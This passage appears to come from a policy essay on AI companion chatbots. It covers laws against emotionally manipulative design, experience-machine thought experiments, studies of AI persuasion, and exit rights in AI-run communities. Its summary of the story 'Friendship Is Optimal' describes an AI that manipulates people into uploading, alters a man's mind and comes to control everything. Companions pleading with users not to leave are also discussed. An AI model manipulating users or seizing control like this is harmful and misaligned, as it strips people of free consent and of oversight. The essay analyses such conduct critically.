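New York's S9051B goes further than any of these. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The official text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that providers may not offer to minors. They include suggesting that the companion is alive or feels human emotions, implying that it has a personal relationship with the user, flattering the user, and making "emotional appeals".

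A companion chatbot that tells a child it exists solely for her and needs her to stay breaks the law whether or not she was saying goodbye, even though no item on the list mentions leaving. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo specifically described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. A contract can't waive a provider's liability.

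The law is also much broader than its title suggests. It covers any generative AI system that converses and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with exceptions for narrow business uses, so it probably covers general assistants. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says that companies may have to restrict homework help and coding tools, and that the vague wording raises free-speech problems. The group has an obvious interest, but its complaint about vagueness has some basis, because the text doesn't make clear whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is forbidden flattery or ordinary kindness.

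The rule on memory may do harm. It bars companion chatbots from using health or personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts, but the chatbot might not be allowed to warn her. Akbulut and colleagues also found little sign that memory creates attachment. Their trial involved adults, so it is a poor guide to how children respond, but it still supports making an exception for safety, as Adam's Law does.

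| | Notice that it is an AI | Breaks | When a user wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone who would be misled; all known minors | Reminder every three hours (known minors) | Nothing |
| California, Adam's Law | Minors, repeated in long sessions | One hour at a time, two hours a day (minors, by default) | No discouraging breaks (minors) |
| Washington | Everyone every three hours; minors hourly | No discouraging breaks (minors) | No simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment (minors) |
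| Oregon | Required | Reminder every three hours (minors) | No simulated distress (minors) |
| New York, S9051B | Left to a separate 2025 law | Nothing | No emotional appeals at any time (minors) |

Under New York's law, a provider may offer the forbidden features only after checking that the user isn't a minor. If Ruth lived in New York, her companion couldn't plead with her until she had proved that she was 24. A teenager loses the same protection when she turns 18, although she may be no better at leaving than she was the day before.

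### Europe's KIDS Act and AI Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would be the EU's first law to directly address AI companions. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would apply to companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. Chatbots could not reuse what a minor told them in earlier conversations except where safety required it. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

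The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, and the ban protects adults too. It covers systems that distort a person's behaviour through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to show that an employee wanted Ruth to feel guilty.

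Significant harm would be harder to show. A plea that keeps Ruth chatting for another minute and a half hardly harms her. A year of pleas might cause significant harm, but a regulator would have to separate their effect from the effects of her loneliness and everything she likes about the app. The KIDS Act would avoid this problem with a test based on a design's likely effects, which could apply before anyone has been harmed. But a provider would then have to predict when a child's attachment will turn into dependence.

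Roeingh places the grey area where a companion acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws her away from people. Providers could test for all three before launch. It is harder to say what they should do about a chatbot that is simply patient, kind and always available. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention how companies train their models, though training may produce their warm, agreeable manner. If regulators used signs of overreliance like those Nguyen and colleagues looked for in chat histories, they could at least check a provider's predictions against what its users later wrote.

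The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed at dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The act could matter more to Ruth than the KIDS Act, because consumer law protects adults. But a proposal would only begin negotiations, and EU laws of this kind usually take well over a year to be agreed and longer to start applying.

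### Whether reminders help

The protection these laws most often give adults is a notice that the companion isn't human, which is useful to someone who doesn't know. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Washington also requires providers to stop a companion from claiming to be human when a user asks. This seems useful for a user who is confused or delusional.

For people like Ruth, the evidence is indirect and not very encouraging, since teenagers felt guilt or grief even when they knew their companion was artificial. But Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that beliefs about AI consciousness can drift during use, and a repeated reminder might slow that drift. The reminder would have to address consciousness, though, because Ruth can accept that her companion isn't human and still suspect that it suffers when she leaves.

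Reminders that a companion chatbot is not a person could also hurt users. Someone who talks to a companion because she has nobody else might respond by seeking out other people, or she might just feel lonelier. Providers could test this by randomly varying the wording and frequency of reminders among consenting users, then measuring their mood, their use of the app and how much they saw other people. They could also test a notice about manipulative tactics, which De Freitas's research suggests would be more useful. Until somebody runs such trials, legislatures that require hourly reminders won't know whether they help.

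### Adults who can cancel and still don't leave

The American laws would let an adult like Ruth find out that her companion is an AI and, if the FTC or her city is active enough, cancel her subscription without much trouble. In the four states whose provisions on leaving appear in the table, the rules against manipulating a user who wants to leave protect only minors.

General consumer law may fill part of the gap. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy. A provider whose companion pleaded whenever a subscriber tried to cancel might also violate the 2010 act, which requires a simple way to stop the charges. But the act covers only Ruth's payments, so it does not help her if she uses the free version, or if she cancels and keeps talking to the companion without paying.

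Many adults want a companion that flirts, flatters and remembers them, which is a respectable reason for treating them differently from minors. New York's list would take all of those features away from people who are content with them. The same reason hardly applies to the narrower clauses in Washington and Oregon. An adult who wants a romantic companion loses very little if the chatbot has to let her leave without pressure, provided she can still ask for a jealous character in a story and step out of the story when she likes. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* reproduces testimony that asked Washington legislators to protect all users from manipulation because many adults are vulnerable too, but the final clause covers only minors.

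A weaker measure would be to let adults choose the restricted version that providers admitting children in California will soon have to build. That version sends no notifications, stops after two hours and doesn't suggest that the user needs to come back. Offering it to adults should take providers little extra work, though it would reduce engagement. Ruth could switch the restrictions on at noon, when she is thinking clearly, and the provider could make her wait a day before switching them off. She would still miss the companion and have few friends to ring, but she would no longer get notifications urging her to come back on a bad evening.

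## Proposals to guarantee exit from simulated worlds and whole communities

Companion chatbot laws are written for users who have a life outside the app to go back to. Ruth's has become empty, but it still exists. A simulated world or a community whose rules an AI system sets could replace a user's outside life altogether. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined versions of both, without the AI, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine gives people whatever experiences they choose while they float in a tank. His "framework for utopia" is a world of many communities with different ways of life, and anyone may leave their own.

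### People who imagine they are already inside

In Nozick's original version of the experience machine, a customer picks two years of experiences from a library. Once inside, she doesn't know that she is in a tank. After two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them. He was arguing against the theory that how well a life goes for the person living it depends only on how it feels from the inside. Some later experiments also bear on consent, because they asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine.

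Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who answered, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard had reversed the question in 2010, telling students to imagine that their whole life so far had been a simulation and that they could now unplug. In one version, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and only three of 24 chose to unplug. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives this 13% as the share who would unplug, without mentioning the prison. A fairer figure is the 59% who stayed in the machine when told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew. In 2011, Basil Smith asked a more varied group a similar question, and 71% stayed.

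About one person in six would enter the machine, but well over half would stay if they were already there. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an unreasonable tendency to prefer things as they are. Smith points out that the two choices also affect people's relationships differently, and his experiments suggest that this difference may make the bias look stronger than it is. Someone who unplugs loses everyone she has ever known, even if they were simulated, and it isn't irrational to mind such a large loss. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

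To reduce the bias, Weijers asked other students whether a stranger should connect. In 2011, 48% of 93 students said yes. When the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine, 60% of 124 said yes. Weijers later reworded the second scenario to make clear that the stranger's decisions in the machine were not real, and 55% said yes. Choosing for somebody else seems to have made more difference than the stranger's history did, though the groups and the wording varied too much to be sure. People may also be more careless with a stranger's life than with their own. Still, it would be worth asking Ruth whether a stranger in her position should delete the app. If she says yes, she should have some explanation of why she keeps it herself.

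Whether people accept a simulated experience also depends on how it is offered. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) found that 29% of people would plug into a machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a different choice, because someone who takes the pill still sees the world as it is. That may be why people accept it. An AI companion is much more like the pill than the machine. Ruth installed an app without ever being offered a year of evenings in a simulation, which she would probably have refused.

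### A story in which a yes is enough

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), an online story by Iceman, is about an AI that runs a game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its programmer has instructed it to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI works out how to upload human minds into the game, a process that destroys the body. According to the summary on TV Tropes, it needs people's consent to upload them and may not coerce them, but the consent needn't be informed, and the AI can persuade them however it likes. It plays on a student's loneliness and lack of success with women. It gets an executive, Lars, drunk before trying to persuade him. Eventually nearly everyone on Earth agrees to be uploaded.

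The AI's rules require only the last of the five parts of informed consent that Beauchamp and Faden list, and saying the right words is enough to satisfy it. A later episode suggests that also requiring people to be sober and know the facts wouldn't fix this. Lars hates his first month as a pony and asks the AI to alter his mind so that he will enjoy it. He then asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would want this sooner, and realises that it has just done so. He would have refused at the start. By the time he asks, he knows what life as a pony is like and what he is asking for, and his misery is real. But the AI wanted him to ask, and it controlled everything that led him to do so.

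The AI also makes the alternative to uploading worse, because life on Earth declines as doctors and other essential workers leave for the game. Nobody threatens those who remain, but each person who accepts the offer makes it harder for the next to refuse, just as each student who uses TikTok makes it harder for other students to quit. The last people on Earth could therefore complain that the offer had unfairly taken away their other options, whereas the first volunteers, many of whom were terminally ill, could not.

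Uploaded people have no right to leave the simulated world. The AI lets some of them die if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values, so the only way out requires approval from the AI they want to get away from.

According to *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, readers split evenly over whether the ending is a utopia or a horrifying dystopia, and a typical reaction is that it would be hell but better than the world today. Both sides can be partly right, since the ponies may well have good lives but most of them never gave valid consent.

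### How persuasive AI is outside fiction

The story depends on an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Real systems are nowhere near that, but they do persuade people better than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. They remained less persuasive than AI even after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

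The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart. In a separate experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7.

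In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument about politics.

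Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power in these studies has not carried over to the real world at all. That may be true of elections, but companion apps are different because their users choose to come back every day, and the subject of leaving comes up whenever a user tries to leave. The conversation is then more like the open argument that moved people by 21 points than the occasional remark that moved them by one. The figure for companions could still be higher or lower, because how firmly people hold opinions about economic policy is a poor guide to how firmly they hold to decisions about their own lives.

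Two studies had different results on whether it helps to warn people that an AI will try to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. In one version of its experiment on British policy issues, people saw the chatbot's actual instructions before the chat began. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations meant to talk people out of conspiracy theories, found no detectable difference when people knew the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by about nine points. The second study could have missed a fairly small effect. Warnings may also do little against good evidence and more against a one-sided case, which would be a reason to want them.

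A persuaded person can still consent. Beauchamp and Faden's account of autonomy allows persuasion by reasons, and a doctor who talks a frightened patient into a necessary operation doesn't wrong her. But if accurate and inaccurate claims persuade equally well, a person's agreement is weak evidence that the reasons were good, so someone other than the persuader has to check them.

### Communities that anyone may leave

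Nozick's framework is meant to make a community trustworthy without anyone having to check what it tells its members. In the idealised version, people can create new worlds at will and move between them freely. If a community takes more from a member than it gives her, another will gain by offering her a better deal, so she leaves. The communities that survive are those whose members can't find a better one that would accept them. They can be as strict or strange as their members like, provided a central authority protects the right to leave.

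This depends on free movement. In Nozick's ideal world, people can leave a community without losing anything, and competition keeps improving the alternatives. In the real world, leaving is harder, so communities can treat their members worse before those members leave, as Ruth's provider can.

Nozick knew that real people can't move for free and don't know about every community. He also wrote that children must somehow learn what else the world offers, but that their parents may think it important that they don't.

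Chandran Kukathas defends a harsher version in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argues that people should be free to associate on any terms, provided nobody stops a member from leaving, and that the state should not make religious or cultural groups more liberal. He accepts that some groups will treat people badly, including children, and that a member may lose a great deal by leaving, but he thinks she is still free to leave. He is more afraid of a state with the power to correct every group it disapproves of. In an earlier article, *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he says that the freedom to leave has substance only if a wider society is willing to take people in.

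Leaving a community can mean losing everything one has. Hutterites are a Christian group who hold all property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men whose Manitoba colony had expelled them for joining another church asked for a share of the assets they had spent years building up. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing, and any member thinking of leaving could expect the same. On Kukathas's account, such a member is still free to leave, even though he has a very strong reason to keep his doubts to himself.

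In *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), Susan Moller Okin replies to defences of this kind that in many patriarchal groups, the people with most reason to leave are the least able to. A girl whose parents take her out of school early, marry her off young and teach her that her place is to obey will have no qualifications, no money and perhaps no idea that she could live differently. Telling her at 18 that she is free to leave does not help her. Okin adds that even a realistic exit is a poor remedy, because it forces a woman to choose between fair treatment and her family, faith and home.

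Okin's argument is stronger. Kukathas is right that a state with the power to reform any group can do great harm, but the power to keep children in school until they can earn a living elsewhere is much smaller. Her argument is weak in that it sets no obvious limit on state interference. Nearly all upbringings make some lives hard to imagine, so a state that tried to keep every option open would have to interfere with them all.

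Her argument is strongest for a child who grows up inside an AI-managed world. Unlike Ruth, who lived 24 years without a companion, a child who had confided in one since she was four could not compare life with and without it. The companion itself could be her main source of information about life without it.

### Leaving and complaining

A community whose members can leave may still not improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argues that members of a declining organisation can either leave, which he calls exit, or complain and try to change it, which he calls voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a state school declines, for example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it move their children to private schools, and the state school keeps declining without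 its best critics. Hirschman also noted that a lazy monopolist may even welcome the departure of its critics.

The same could happen with companion apps. Suppose a provider makes its companions clingier, and the users who delete the app are those who mind most and can most easily leave. The provider then receives fewer complaints, and its remaining users are on average more dependent than before. An exit right by itself would speed this up.

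But voice without exit is also weak. Okin had used Hirschman's idea in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) to explain why the spouse who would lose less from a divorce tends to get their way in the marriage. Because a credible threat to leave makes people listen, a guaranteed exit has some value even to those who never use it. If Replika's users could have quickly moved their companions to a competitor, Luka would have had more reason to consult them before removing a feature they were paying for.

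### An authority that enforces exit

Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) tries to address the worry about children within a scheme like Nozick's. People who can't agree on how to live sail to empty islands and found whatever societies they want. The central government, UniGov, only prevents wars, deals with problems that spread between islands, such as pollution, and makes sure that anyone can leave and that children learn about the other islands.

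UniGov would need considerable power to do even this. A strict religious island could let an official tell its teenagers about the alternatives once a year, then spend the rest of the year teaching them that outsiders are damned. To find out whether those teenagers could really leave, UniGov would have to examine how their parents and teachers raised them, and then it would no longer be neutral between ways of life. Kukathas would call this the overbearing state he warned about. Okin could reply that without such a state, the islands' daughters have no exit. Their disagreement applies to Alexander's scheme too, though the scheme at least leaves the question to a body with no stake in keeping anybody on a particular island.

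Nobody on the islands can leave UniGov itself. That is tolerable if its powers are few and its citizens can vote it out. It would be much more worrying if an AI system filled UniGov's role, as one does by the end of *Friendship Is Optimal*. By then, the AI that runs the simulated world has also absorbed everything outside it, so there is no one left to appeal to.

### Proposals for digital people and AI-run communities

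Detailed plans for exit rights in AI-run societies are still scarce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers such rights for digital people, meaning minds that run on computers. It suggests that those who are sentient should be able to say they want to leave their circumstances. Because somebody could easily restart a deleted mind from a saved copy, it also raises the possibility of a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. It is cautious about granting too many rights, since some could help AI systems take power.

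This right would need careful wording. Suppose a digital person decides in June to leave a simulated town for good, and the operator deletes her and restarts a copy saved in May. The copy has never objected, and the operator could truthfully say that she is content. A ban on restarting copies would have to include those saved before the objection. Leaving would also be harder for her than for Ruth, who only has to close an app. A digital person has no body to wake up in, so she would need another computer, an owner willing to run her on it and some way to pay.

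*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes giving communities the authority to contest, revise and even shut down AI systems that shape their lives, rather than a right to leave them. It argues that rights to an explanation or an appeal don't settle who decides what a system is for. Community authority suits arrangements that people can't sensibly leave individually, such as software that allocates a city's housing, and would have suited the students who wanted TikTok switched off for everyone. For AI companions it has the same drawback as the Chinese closures, because a majority could shut down a service that other people were happy with.

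*Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) has a chapter on exit from blockchain communities, whose members govern themselves partly through shared software. It covers whether people who leave may take their assets with them, when a community may expel someone, and whether it may put up barriers to newcomers. The Hutterites faced the same questions. The book recommends that founders settle them at the start because the answers constrain how they build the software. This is good advice for any AI-run community, since a right to withdraw property is of little use if the software has no function for withdrawing it.

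### What a working guarantee needs

These arguments suggest five conditions for a usable exit right. People must know the alternatives, which Okin's girl does not. They also need somewhere to go, as Kukathas concedes, and the resources to get there and start again, which the Hutterites lost. Someone outside the arrangement must enforce the right, because an exit that the AI can refuse is not a right. Finally, the person's mind must still be able to want to leave. After the AI altered his mind, Lars would have stayed even if he had been free to go and had a house and an income on Earth.

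Proposals to guarantee exit often include periodic exits and cooling-off periods. With periodic exits, everyone comes out at fixed intervals and decides again whether to go back. A cooling-off period lets new members cancel before joining becomes final.

| | Periodic exit | Cooling-off period after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | Helps if the break is long and unsupervised | Helps only if she looks into them |
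| Somewhere to go | Doesn't create it | Her old life is still there |
| Resources | Somebody must fund the break | She hasn't yet given anything up |
| Outside enforcer | Needs one, every time | Needs one, once |
| A mind able to want to leave | May help if the influence wears off | Works only before she has changed |

Nozick's experience machine already has a periodic exit, but ten minutes every two years is too short. The customer has time to choose more experiences from the library but not to find out whether anyone outside remembers them. The exit can also put people off. In Weijers's experiment, 9% of those who refused to plug in gave reasons such as that coming out every two years would be depressing.

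A better break would have to last longer than the grief of leaving. In one row of Ruth's table, staying is worth 40 points a year, life outside is worth 50 and the grief of leaving subtracts 20. If that grief is spread evenly over the first ten weeks, each of those weeks outside is worth 50/52 − 2, or about −1 point, and each later week is worth nearly 1, compared with 40/52, or about 0.8, for a week inside. If her break lasts two weeks, she will experience only the bad part and conclude that life outside is miserable. She would need about three months to notice that it is slightly better, and longer if her friends have drifted away and she has to make new ones.

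Many Amish communities give their teenagers something like a periodic exit. From about 16 until they decide whether to join the church, they have more freedom, and some try out cars, phones and parties. The great majority then join. This is better evidence of consent than if they had never been offered a choice. But most of them left school at about 14, and their family and friends are Amish, so they can try the outside world's amusements but don't get a fair trial of living there. Their decisions might be different if a whole group of friends left together. The same is true of a simulated world, where members who take their breaks at different times won't find the people they know outside.

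The experiments on the experience machine also suggest that a person's answer may depend on when she is asked. Someone inside tends to favour staying in, and after three months outside she may favour staying out, in both cases because she prefers her present state. Whoever runs the scheme could ask her once before the break and again near the end. If she gives the same answer both times, a preference for her present state can't explain it. If her answers differ, neither should commit her for long.

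Cooling-off periods work best against a decision that one conversation produced. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If we assume that it faded at a constant rate over ten months, the share left after t months is

(1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(t/10).

At that rate, about 92% of the effect remains after two weeks and about 56% after three months. Persuasion probably fades faster at first, so the true figures may be lower, but the 14 days European consumers get to change their minds could easily be too short. A waiting period is also useless if the persuader keeps talking to the person. The people in the study had gone back to their ordinary lives, whereas Ruth would spend her 14 days chatting with the companion she was supposed to be reconsidering. An irreversible step such as uploading would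 require months away from whoever proposed it.

A cooling-off period also comes too early to deal with a transformative experience, because it ends before the person has changed. Periodic exits come later, so they might help, but only if the change wears off outside. They would not have helped Lars, who would have kept his new tastes after leaving. For changes like his, the only safeguard that would work is a limit on what the arrangement may do to people's minds, such as a rule that nobody may consent to an alteration while the party offering it controls their living conditions.

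People outside could help with slower changes. A boarding school or nursing home is easier to trust if relatives can visit without an appointment and speak to residents alone. An AI-managed world could give each member the same right to private contact with someone they named before entering. A member's sister, for example, would remember what she was like before and would earn nothing if the member stayed. The sister might notice that the member had stopped asking about home, and could ask the outside enforcer to arrange a break. But the sister might be wrong, or controlling, like the relatives one patient with bipolar disorder feared, so she shouldn't be able to pull anyone out on her own.
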